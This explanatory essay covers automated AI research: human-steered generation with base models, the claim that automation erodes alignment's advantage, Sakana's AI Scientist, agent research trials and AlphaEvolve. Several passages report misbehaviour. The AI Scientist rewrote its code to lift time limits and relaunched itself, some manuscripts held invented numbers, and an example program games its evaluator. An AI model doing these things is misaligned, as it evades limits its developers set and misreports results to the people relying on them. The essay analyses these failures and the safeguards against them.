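# Automated research loops, compute-rich labs and the alignment advantage of human-steered ideas

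## What advantage might human-steered text generation give alignment research?

An automated research loop is an AI system that proposes ideas, tests them by experiment and uses the results to propose new ones, without a person at each step. AI developers have begun to use such loops for AI research, which divides roughly into two fields. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, or cheaper to train and run. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and to check whether they do. Many alignment researchers fear that a very capable system with the wrong goals could take control away from humanity, so they want their field to advance faster than capabilities research. They therefore judge a research tool partly by its alignment advantage, which is how much more it speeds up alignment research than capabilities research.

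*Cyborgism* (Kees and Janus, 2023) proposes that people guide a language model's text by hand, choosing each continuation. Research is idea-bound when a shortage of good ideas holds it back most, and compute-bound when a shortage of computing power for testing ideas does. If alignment research is more idea-bound than capabilities research, a tool that helps people think should benefit it more. Automated loops complicate this because they use computing power to produce ideas as well as test them, and a large AI developer has far more computing power than a university group or a non-profit.

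### Base models, steering and Loom

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token. Its training text includes novels, manuals and forum arguments, and it can continue a document in any of those styles. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers usually train the base model further, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns people's judgements of the model's outputs into a reward signal. The result is an assistant like ChatGPT, which tends to answer the question, and to do so in much the same way each time.

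Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, described base models as "simulators" in a 2022 post. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (ukc10014, 2023), a guide for newcomers, traces a cluster of research programmes to that post. One of them is cyborgism, which AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, two training programmes for alignment researchers, included in their 2023 editions. Unlike an agent, which chooses actions that serve its goals, a simulator only predicts how a text will continue. Any characters or purposes that appear belong to the text, and a different opening produces different characters. Because the simulator has no fixed aim to keep the text on course, the text drifts over several pages.

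In human-steered generation, a person supplies the aim. Janus started using the method in 2020 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that was then the only public way to use OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The best of several continuations was typically far better than the first, but each retry took about 15 seconds and the game couldn't save alternatives. Janus saved them in linked documents and then in a branching diagram, and later wrote a web app that ran many game sessions at once and showed up to a dozen continuations together. After getting direct access to GPT-3, Janus built Loom, an interface that stores text as a tree.

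A Loom user writes or pastes an opening, and the model produces several continuations. The user reads them, discards any that went wrong, picks one, perhaps adds half a sentence, and generates again from there. The user can also return to any earlier branching point and follow a continuation they passed over. Janus usually branches again within a paragraph, generating fewer than five continuations on average but sometimes a hundred or more. Janus's largest tree of continuations is about 10,000 pages long, and its longest branch is about 300 pages.

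Most of the control comes from selection. Picking one of N equally likely continuations adds at most log₂ N bits to the text, or about 2.3 bits for one out of five and 6.6 for one out of a hundred. Reading twenty times as much gives less than three times as much control at any one point, but the control adds up over successive choices. This fits Janus's report that an operator can constrain any feature of the text, but only a limited number at once. It also explains the preference for base models, since a user can only select among continuations that differ.

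### Why leave the model as it is?

Kees and Janus wrote shortly after OpenAI published a plan to have language models do much of alignment research, with people mostly overseeing the work. They thought this was dangerous. A base model makes a poor research assistant because it does not pursue a goal, loses track of long documents, has to be told facts such as today's date in its prompt, and produces wildly varying output. Making it an autonomous assistant requires fixing all of these weaknesses, and each fix is also a step toward an agent that could act against people. Kees and Janus argued that dangerous agents would follow soon after the assistant became really useful, leaving only a short period in which it could help with alignment. They extended the argument to systems that only carry out orders or only answer questions, which need much the same fixes.

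Kees and Janus propose having the human fill the model's gaps instead of repairing the model. Some of its weaknesses then become useful. Text that drifts easily is also easy to redirect. A model without a long memory comes to a problem fresh, unlike a person who has been stuck on it for a month. It will also reason from an impossible assumption. Variance is harmful in a mass-market product, where one absurd answer makes headlines, but it helps a researcher who reads twenty continuations and needs one good one. Kees and Janus called the combination of person and model a "cyborg", on the condition that the human is "the only one steering".

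Part of the hoped-for advantage is that nobody has to make the model more agent-like. The rest has to come from a difference between capabilities research and alignment research. Kees and Janus described capabilities research as much more empirical, with shorter feedback loops, more explicit mathematics and progress made largely by trial and error. They described alignment research as wordier and more philosophical, and wrote that it "often lacks contact with reality". In a footnote they exempted some directions, such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute. If this description is right, a tool that produces and recombines text suits alignment research better, because so much of that work consists of framing problems in words.

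They also considered the less flattering explanation that alignment is an immature field whose good work will eventually look like capabilities research. They answered that this gives capabilities researchers too much credit. In their view, the mathematics in capabilities papers often dresses up an intuition, and progress really comes from someone trying something that happens to work. But they admitted that people who have got this far with so little understanding might gain a great deal from better thinking. If trial and error keeps working, researchers may not notice that they are short of ideas. In that case, a good ideation tool could help capabilities research as much as alignment research, or more.

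Kees and Janus called the prospect of dual use the "weakest link" in their case. They expected almost anything they built to serve both fields, and they left finding methods that would help only alignment for future study. In the meantime, they proposed keeping the tools within the alignment community, but conceded that the better the methods worked, the harder they would be to confine.

The evidence that human-steered generation speeds up research was mostly anecdotal, by its proponents' own description. The best of it comes from Janus, who reported after about six months of intensive use that GPT-3 was too weak to have been of massive direct help with alignment research. It had suggested framings and concepts, and a collaborator's new ideas so often matched something GPT-3 had already produced that this became a running joke. The larger benefit was indirect, a feel for how such models behave.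 In 2020, Janus wrote about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step, two years before it became widely known. The example illustrates the value of human-steered generation but also the dual-use problem, because chain-of-thought prompting makes a model more capable whoever uses it.

### How much can a person in the loop speed things up?

Readers of *Cyborgism* raised a more basic difficulty. Under Amdahl's law, a rule of computer engineering, the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits how much the whole job can speed up. If a machine does a share p of the work k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/k), which cannot exceed 1/(1 − p) however fast the machine is. A researcher who delegates half of a 40-hour week still has 20 hours of work, so they can at most double their output. Delegating 90 per cent leaves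 four hours and limits output to ten times the original. One commenter gave those two limits. Another expected far less in practice, and said they would be very surprised if the method improved research rates by even 50 per cent.

Human-steered generation is especially vulnerable to this objection because someone has to read each batch of continuations before the next paragraph can begin. The human hours required therefore grow with the length of the text, and faster chips don't reduce them. An autonomous system doesn't have this limit, so the second commenter concluded that agents would be more effective.

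Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, so it puts no limit on the value of an idea that a researcher would otherwise never have had. Kees and Janus had already granted that speeding up existing tasks "will only buy us so much", and placed their main hope in kinds of thinking that neither a person nor a model could do alone. But nobody in the exchange could point to alignment research that had required such thinking, and Janus's testimony about GPT-3 includes no example.

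The ceiling also creates an incentive to automate the human's part. Kees and Janus warned that even in a system where the human is the source of all the goals, it "will always be really tempting" to record what the human does and automate it, which would save effort and let the work scale. Loom makes the recording easy because each session leaves a tree that shows, at every branching point, the available continuations and the one that an expert chose. Developers train assistants on comparisons of this kind, so a large enough collection of Loom trees could teach a model to do the choosing. Kees and Janus's own longer-term plans come close to this. They suggested adapting models to individual operators with data from steering sessions, and noted that if done carelessly this could slide into ordinary capabilities research.

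### Does the person really stay in control?

One commenter also challenged the claim that the human alone steers, saying the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person keeps control over the cyborg they have become part of. Dupuis, the post's first author (listed there as Nicholas Kees), agreed that the question was important but asked whether it applied to cyborgs any more than to other arrangements with a human in the loop. He saw the agenda's purpose as working out how to build systems in which the human remains fully in control, so the condition that defines a cyborg was a research goal at that stage.

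A different commenter, sympathetic to the project, thought that "the human is doing the steering" captured something important but was false without qualification, because the model's own passages also influence where the text goes. A person who picks one continuation out of five adds a couple of bits of information, while the paragraph itself contains much that the person neither chose nor foresaw. Janus's story of how Loom got its name is an example. During a fight scene in one of the AI Dungeon texts, a character began to explain a "Loom of Time". Janus steered another character into asking about it, and one of the resulting branches contained an operating manual for the device, including its interface. Janus had been selecting for revelations about the problem then on their mind, but had not decided that there would be a manual. Although Janus steered throughout, the model's text shaped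 what they went on to build.

Long sessions can further blur the line between the user's ideas and the model's. One user described feeling no barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text. Janus had experienced this too and had designed interfaces to induce it, but added that seeing many continuations side by side weakens the effect by showing how arbitrary each one is. This kind of tool was supposed to be safer than an autonomous assistant because the research direction would come entirely from the human. These experiences weaken that assurance, though they don't make a base model an agent with plans of its own.

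### The argument that automation removes the advantage

Suppose that human-steered generation did favour alignment in 2023. Whether it still does, once machines can run the whole cycle of research, depends on an argument with five steps:

1. Alignment research is more idea-bound than capabilities research.
2. Human-steered generation therefore helps alignment research more.
3. Automated research loops turn ideas into something that computing power can buy.
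4. Capabilities labs hold most of the computing power.
5. So the alignment advantage disappears.

*Cyborgism* asserts something close to the opening premise when it contrasts an empirical field with a philosophical one, but it does not frame the contrast in terms of ideas and compute. It offers only a heavily hedged hope that human steering helps alignment more. The remaining steps are later additions. The post does not discuss who owns computing power, and the closest it comes to discussing ideas that compute can produce is its warning about automating the human's choices.

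Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team when it published its alignment plan and has since moved to Anthropic, has doubted from the start that alignment is short of ideas. The critique *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes him as writing in March 2022 that most of the time spent on empirical alignment research resembles time spent on machine-learning research in general. He concluded that by the time an AI system could contribute much to alignment, machine-learning research might already be getting automated. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he reported that decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time.

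However, even a small share of the time can be the bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, if taste takes up one hour in twenty and machines do everything else instantly, research speeds up twentyfold but can't go any faster. Leike allowed for a bottleneck of this sort. His evidence also comes from a team at a large developer that trains and tests real models. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, separates empirical alignment research, which looks like normal science, from conceptual alignment research. The wordy, philosophical field that Kees and Janus described is mostly conceptual. The premise looks plausible for that kind of work but doubtful for the experimental work that takes up most of the time of a team like Leike's.

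OpenAI stated the idea behind the third premise in 2023, when it announced a project to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then scale it up with "vast amounts of compute". For this project, it set aside a fifth of the computing power it had secured. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that such a system would also be a human-level capabilities researcher, because alignment draws on general skills and can't be separated off as a narrow domain. On his view, the compute meant for alignment would help both fields.

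*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* gives an early estimate of how much alignment work AI could do. It supposes that a developer trains a model for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips of the time, and that 100 tokens of the model's output advance alignment as much as one second of a human researcher's work. Copies of the model running on the same chips could then produce about 20 million tokens per second, which equals the output of 200,000 researchers working around the clock. Each copy would produce about 50 tokens per second, half the pace of a person, so the total would come from about 400,000 copies running in parallel.

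Whether many automated researchers can make up for a shortage of ideas depends on how much each idea has to build on earlier ones. Nate Soares, in *A note about differential technological development*, argued that alignment is short of serial labour, in which each step has to wait for the one before, rather than labour that many people can share. If he is right, compute mostly adds the wrong kind of labour. Leike was more optimistic. He suggested that models could try many things, including ones that a researcher with better taste would have skipped, then filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones until they are trustworthy. He also reported that Anthropic's Claude models have passed his team's research brainstorming interview since Sonnet 3.7, but an interview only tests whether ideas sound promising, so this is weak evidence of their worth. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested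 ideas more directly in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents propose training methods and data themselves, then scored the results on safety benchmarks.

The fourth premise describes the holders of compute as capabilities labs, but OpenAI's pledge and Leike's post both came from companies that build frontier models and also employ alignment researchers. The same hardware can serve either field, so its effect depends on how a company divides it between them.

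Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion also assumes that a unit of compute is as useful for producing alignment ideas as it is for capabilities ideas. A loop keeps the ideas that its evaluator, which may be a program, model or person, scores highly. Leike wrote that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, those without clear criteria of success. If many alignment questions are of that sort while capabilities questions can be scored numerically, the loops will speed up capabilities research more, and the alignment advantage will become a disadvantage. If alignment researchers can find good measures for their own problems, their research could speed up too, and the balance would then depend on how much compute each field receives.

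## Can a pipeline go from idea to finished paper without a person?

If computing power can produce research ideas, we should see it in a system that turns computing power into whole research papers. The best-documented such system is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI developed with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. It takes a topic in machine learning, comes up with an idea, runs the experiments and writes a conference-style paper. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced the first version and *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) the second. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, described and tested both. The researchers chose machine learning because its experiments usually take place entirely on a computer, so a program can run them.

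### From a topic to a manuscript

The process starts with an archive of ideas, and a language model proposes variations and extensions of them. Each new entry has a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan and the model's own scores out of ten for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. To check novelty, the model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, for up to ten rounds, refining its query as it goes. It discards ideas that look too similar to published work.

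Before the 2024 version could start, a person had to give it a template, which was working code for a simple experiment, such as training a small language model on Shakespeare. A coding assistant called Aider then edited the template to carry out up to five experiments in a row. If one crashed, Aider used the error message to try to fix the code, up to four times. The system recorded each result in a journal, which it used to plan the next experiment and later to write the paper.

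Some of the edits got around limits the developers had set. Sakana AI reported that when experiments took too long, the system changed its code to extend the time limit instead of making them faster. In another run, it wrote code that launched itself repeatedly. The developers recommended running the system in a sandbox, an isolated environment where such code can do little damage.

The 2025 version writes its first program from scratch, without a template, and usually gets its data from Hugging Face, a public repository. Its ideas begin as short proposals that resemble a paper's abstract, so they don't depend on a particular piece of code, and it searches the literature while forming them. In the setup Lu and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 proposes ideas and criticises code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, and OpenAI's GPT-4o examines the figures.

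Both versions write the paper by filling in a blank conference template from the notes and plots, and they search further for work to cite. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, then scores the manuscript. A complete run of the newer version takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

### How the tree search works

The newer version replaced the fixed sequence of experiments with a tree. Each node is one attempt at an experiment and stores its plan, code, results, figures and any error message. To make a node, Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan and a program, which the system runs immediately. If the program crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If it finishes, the system plots the results and GPT-4o inspects the plots. If GPT-4o finds a flaw such as a missing legend or a misleading axis, the system also marks the node as buggy.

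The system then picks several nodes to extend at the same time. With a preset probability, it tries to repair a buggy node. Otherwise it tries to improve a working node, which GPT-4o selects as most promising based on performance, the course of training and the quality of the plots. Each repair or improvement becomes a new node attached to the old one, and the cycle repeats. This is much like Loom, except that a model decides which branch to grow.

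The search has four stages, each with its own tree:

1. Get a basic version of the experiment to run.
2. Tune settings such as the learning rate until training is stable on at least two datasets.
3. Carry out the main experiments.
4. Run ablations, which remove or change one part of the method at a time to find out which parts matter.

The third and fourth stages continue until they use up their computing budget. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node, and the next stage starts from there. The system also repeats some experiments with different random seeds to report an average and a spread.

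One run tested the hypothesis that slowing down learning in certain weights would stop an image classifier from relying on shortcuts. The first node built a set of digit images with a colour bias. Later nodes fixed a crash, added two more datasets and balanced the combinations of colour and digit. The ablations varied details such as the length of the warm-up. All this work improved the test of an idea that the system had already chosen.

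### The peer-review test

Lu and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The workshop, called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, collected negative results and failures in deep learning. The organisers and a university ethics board had agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones.

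One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and put it in the top 45 per cent of submissions. It reported a negative result about a method meant to help neural networks generalise. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but Lu and colleagues withdrew it because they had decided in advance to withdraw any AI-generated paper. The other two, on mislabelled training data and on detecting crop pests, did not reach the threshold. The developers also reviewed all three and concluded that one met the workshop's standard and none met that of the main conference. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions and the main conference 32 per cent.

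Nobody edited the papers, but the researchers picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking that the idea fitted the workshop, that the code did what the paper claimed and that the formatting was correct. They point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at a higher total cost. That supports their claim that a machine wrote the papers, but it doesn't show that a machine could have found the good one among them, which a loop without a person would also have to do.

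A single acceptance is also weak evidence, because peer review is noisy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, another leading conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. A second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues add that developers can submit many machine-written papers and announce only the successes. Lu and colleagues avoided this by using one venue and reporting all three outcomes. The company Intology met a higher standard in 2025, when the main programme of ACL, a language-technology conference, accepted a paper from its system Zochi. However, people helped prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers.

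### Do better models and more compute improve the papers?

Lu and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to compare many papers cheaply. It has a language model write five reviews according to NeurIPS guidelines, then combines them into one decision. They tested it on ICLR papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. Its balanced accuracy was 66 per cent, the same as human reviewers achieved in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer would also accept and the share of rejected papers that it would also reject, so guessing gives about 50 per cent.

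The Automated Reviewer and the human reviewers had equal totals but made opposite errors. The Automated Reviewer would have accepted 52 per cent of the papers that ICLR rejected, compared with 17 per cent for the humans. It missed 17 per cent of the accepted papers, and the humans missed 52 per cent. They judged different papers, so the comparison is rough. But a system that produces papers in bulk mostly needs a reviewer that rejects weak ones. If 10 papers out of 100 deserved acceptance, a reviewer with the automated error rates would pass about 8 of those 10 and about 47 of the other 90.

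This reviewer gave papers steadily higher scores as Lu and colleagues swapped in newer language models, from GPT-4 to the models of mid-2025. Papers from the most recent models came close, on average, to borderline acceptance at a workshop. Sakana AI called the trend a "scaling law", a term that usually describes how performance changes with a measured quantity such as training compute. The trend here is across model release dates, which reflect many changes at once. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores.

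Lu and colleagues also varied the compute used for each paper by changing the number of nodes in the tree search, up to about 30. Average scores rose with the number of nodes but stayed between roughly 3 and 4 on a ten-point scale. For comparison, the workshop's reviewers gave a 6 to a paper they weakly wanted to accept.

This is the closest the *Nature* paper comes to testing whether more compute produces better ideas, but the result shows only that more compute can improve execution. The system uses extra nodes to make more attempts at running, repairing and extending an experiment after it has settled on a hypothesis. To learn whether compute also improves ideas, researchers would have to let the system generate more hypotheses, keep the experimental budget for each one fixed, and ask experts whether the best ones improved. Newer models may well produce better ideas, but the trend in reviewer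 scores can't show this because each score combines the idea with the code and the writing.

### What does a paper cost?

*The AI Scientist* reported a cost of about $15 per paper in 2024, most of it for the language models that did the coding and writing. In an independent test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) paid $42 in model fees for seven manuscripts, or $6 each. They also spent 25 hours preparing the template, suggesting initial ideas and checking outputs, or about three and a half hours per manuscript. Their experiments were small enough to run without a graphics processor. Running larger experiments could cost more than the language model.

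Producing a paper also costs much less than finding an idea that works. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that starts from an existing paper and tries to improve on its method. Its developers generated about ten ideas for each paper, hoping that one would work. People rejected some of the ideas, and others failed to beat the original method. The report also cites a larger project in which about 5,000 generated ideas led to 21 real innovations, or about one in 240. If testing each idea cost $15, a success at that rate would cost about $3,600. The report notes that academic labs often can't afford to test ideas on a large scale.

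Generating ideas is the easy part. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) ran five agent frameworks 232,800 times and obtained 219,655 valid ideas (94.4 per cent). "Valid" means only that the run finished and a program could extract an idea from it.

### Can the system tell whether an idea is new?

Beel and colleagues tested the template-based version with GPT-4o. They gave it two example ideas for making recommendation algorithms use less energy, and it generated ten more. The system labelled all twelve as novel. One of its own ideas was to process training data in small batches, a standard technique. For one of the supplied ideas, Semantic Scholar already listed papers under exactly the same name. Beel and colleagues blamed the system's reliance on keyword matching.

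Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors that the system could not fix. In one that ran, the system was supposed to compare several settings but used the same one each time, and it never reran the standard method for comparison. Four of the seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. Beel and colleagues compared the results to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, though they thought it remarkable that a machine could produce them at all. Their test covered one small topic and a version of the system that is now two years old.

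Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested the novelty checks alone, with a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the judge. They had a model rewrite each of 95 recent papers as four research proposals, each more heavily disguised than the last. They then gave each check one proposal at a time, along with a small collection of papers that included the original. The check from the first AI Scientist rejected all 380 disguised copies. The check from the second version, which the researchers had to adapt because it gives no final verdict, rejected 362.

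The checks did worse on ideas that were really new. Liu and colleagues had a model generate 3,000 ideas from papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025. Another model then found 407 with at least one contribution that was absent from the earlier literature but that researchers later published. In a sample of 400 of these, the first version's check wrongly rejected 52 per cent and the second version's 39 per cent. Such losses are avoidable, since a check from another system, CoI-Agent, caught 368 of the disguised copies and rejected only 3.8 per cent of the new ideas.

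The two studies found opposite faults, possibly because their designs differed. Beel and colleagues had the system search for papers itself, and it missed relevant ones. Liu and colleagues gave the judge the relevant papers, and it often misclassified similar ideas as repeats. If a check discards good ideas at random, a developer can compensate by generating more. But if it regularly discards the same kind of idea, such as one that builds closely on earlier work, generating more won't help that kind get through.

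The 407 ideas are also evidence in favour of automation. About one generated idea in seven contained something that human researchers later thought worth publishing. This measure is optimistic, because a single matching contribution was enough and a language model did the matching, but it suggests that the supply of ideas has some value.

### Agents attempt unpublished research

Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the central questions of papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but had not yet made public. The agent could not look up the answers. Those researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded its work, so the test did not rely on a numerical score or anonymous reviewers.

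One question, a safety-relevant one from the UK AI Security Institute, was whether a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that detects when a model for tables of data is losing accuracy because the data has changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, full web access and $3,000 for model fees, plus a separate allowance for graphics processors. The $3,000 is 200 times the fee for an AI Scientist paper in 2024. People fixed a software fault, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but gave no advice specific to either question.

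The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. The papers scored 2 out of 6 ("reject") and 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

Both sets of researchers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The problems began when an idea ran into difficulty. The agents tested their hypotheses on small datasets, many of them artificial or hand-picked, and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. In the second project, the agent discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had looked for could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed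 the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach.

Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so they weren't short of compute either. Kirgis and colleagues expected that more time would have led to longer papers with the same central flaws. They repeated the second project with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its full $3,000 budget in just over two days. It found a better dataset but still made no new contribution.

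Two questions are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that a machine had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's designers are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. The study did not include Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models. Still, neither verdict was close, and the graders objected more to the choice of experiments and the reasoning than to problems a larger budget could fix.

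Agents do much better when a program can score every attempt, as in AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms. On open-ended questions, the evidence so far shows that machines can supply first ideas and run experiments in large numbers, but not that they can reliably produce research that experts on the question consider worth having. The agents lacked the judgement to tell whether an idea had failed because it was bad or because it was tested badly, and to find a new direction when the results justified one.

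That judgement will matter more if the developers' longer-term plans succeed. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers, looks forward to communities of AI agents in which each discovery builds on earlier ones. In such a community, an unfounded conclusion that a problem has no solution could stop every later agent from trying to solve it.

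## What does evolutionary code search produce, and who gains from it?

Evolutionary code search works only on problems where a program can score every attempt, so the system doesn't have to judge whether an idea has failed. A language model edits a piece of code, the scoring program measures the result, and the better versions become starting points for further edits. The best-known such system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Google has used it to make its own AI development cheaper, so it is a useful test of whether automatically generated ideas mostly help those who already own the most computing power.

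### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be crude as long as it runs. The user marks the parts of the code that may change, and can add background material such as equations or research papers.

The system then repeats a cycle that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, set out in six lines of pseudocode:

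1. Pick a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from their code, their scores and the instructions.
3. Ask a language model for an edit, written as passages to find and text to replace them with.
4. Apply the edit to the parent to make a child program.
5. Run the evaluator on the child.
6. Store the child in the database with its scores, if it is promising.

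Two models write the edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast, so the system can try many ideas, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes a better one. Neither model changes during the search, so any progress has to accumulate in the database. The prompt can include a program's output as well as its scores, and some newer agents also read training logs to work out why an attempt failed.

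If the system always chose the highest-scoring parent, every program would soon be a variation on the same design. The database therefore keeps the best programs of several types, even when some score lower. It also divides programs into "islands", populations that evolve separately. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that these islands periodically exchange their best members.

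Evaluating a candidate program can take seconds or many hours. To save time, the user can order the tests by difficulty, so that a candidate reaches the slow ones only after doing well on the quick ones. Novikov and colleagues considered it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours to test a single candidate.

### One candidate's path through the loop

Suppose a user wants to place computing jobs on as few machines as possible. Each machine has 10 units of memory, and the test has four jobs that need 3, 4, 6 and 7 units, in that order. The evaluator divides the total memory the jobs need, 20 units, by the total memory of the machines used. Two full machines would give a perfect score of 1.00.

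The starting program, A, gives each job its own machine, so it uses four machines and scores 20/40, or 0.50. An earlier cycle produced program B, which puts each job on the first machine with enough room. The jobs of size 3 and 4 share a machine, but those of size 6 and 7 each need a new one, so B scores 20/30, or 0.67.

The system now has to choose a parent. One rule is to rank the programs by score and pick each with a probability proportional to r^(−α), where r is its rank. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes this rule for a similar system. If α is 0, every program has an equal chance, and if α is very large, the best program is almost always picked. If α is 1, B has a two-in-three chance and A has a one-in-three chance.

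Suppose the system picks B as the parent and A as inspiration. The prompt contains both programs and their scores, and the model proposes a one-line edit that sorts the jobs from largest to smallest before placing them. The child, C, puts 7 on the first machine and 6 on the second, then fits 4 beside the 6 and 3 beside the 7. It uses two machines and scores 1.00. The system adds C to the database, where it becomes the most likely parent for the next cycle. The user could add longer lists of jobs to see where C fails.

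A different edit might make B skip the last job. The resulting program would also use two machines and score 1.00 unless the evaluator checked that every job was assigned to a machine. Without that check, the loop would keep the program and build on it. The system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* therefore has a second agent review candidates and reject any that exploit the scoring function.

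### From FunSearch to new mathematical results

AlphaEvolve builds on FunSearch, a 2023 system from the same laboratory that evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines. FunSearch needed millions of samples from a small language model, and each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can edit files of several hundred lines in any programming language, and needs only thousands of samples. It also benefits from stronger models, which FunSearch did not. Because it can test candidates for hours on AI chips, it can work on code that trains or runs AI models.

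Novikov and colleagues first applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve reached the program behind its new multiplication methods after 15 successive edits. Other gains were much smaller. One problem is to fit 26 circles inside a unit square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.6340 to 2.6358.

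### Savings inside Google

The same method improved how Google's data centres assign jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take more jobs, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve evolved a short function that ranks the available machines for each new job, and a simulator based on past workloads scored each version. Google tested the result on more recent workloads before using it in all its data centres. It has since recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise have gone to waste.

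A second search improved a kernel (a specialised program that runs on AI chips) that multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. AlphaEvolve changed how the kernel divides a large multiplication into smaller ones. The new version ran 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 per cent of training time, which by Amdahl's law is the most that even an infinitely fast version could have saved.

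AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips (TPUs). Software that Google uses later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the result shows that AlphaEvolve can edit chip designs but not that Google needed it to. AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, a kernel for a central operation in language models, 32 per cent faster in one configuration.

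Novikov and colleagues called the gains to AlphaEvolve's own infrastructure and models "moderate" and said each round of feedback took months. If Google cut its training cost by another 1 per cent every three months, the cost would fall by about 4 per cent a year. That rate is far from runaway self-improvement, though the savings can still be worth a great deal of money.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described a system in regular use. Google's engineers use it to help design the next generation of TPUs, including a circuit that Chief Scientist Jeff Dean called counterintuitive but efficient. In two days, it found better rules for deciding what data to keep in fast memory, a task that had taken people months. It also reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20 per cent, and led to compiler changes that cut the storage space software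 takes up by nearly 9 per cent.

These are the company's own figures. Anyone can check a new way of multiplying matrices, but outsiders can't measure Google's data centres or Gemini's training time. The two accounts from 2025 disagree on how much work the kernel search saved. Novikov and colleagues compared a few days of automated search with several months of engineering, but Google DeepMind's launch post, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), compared it with weeks of work. The 2026 account lists successes but doesn't report how many searches failed or what they cost, and it gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

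### Why a percentage saving favours large owners

The same percentage saving is worth more to whoever spends more. An improvement that cuts training costs by 1 per cent saves $10,000 for a laboratory with a $1 million training budget and $10 million for a company with a $1 billion budget.

The saving also has to cover the cost of finding it. If the search costs $100,000 in engineers' time, model fees and test runs, a 1 per cent improvement only pays for itself on a budget of more than $10 million. The small laboratory would lose $90,000, while the large company would save a hundred times what it spent. Large owners can therefore profit from searches that nobody else has a financial reason to run.

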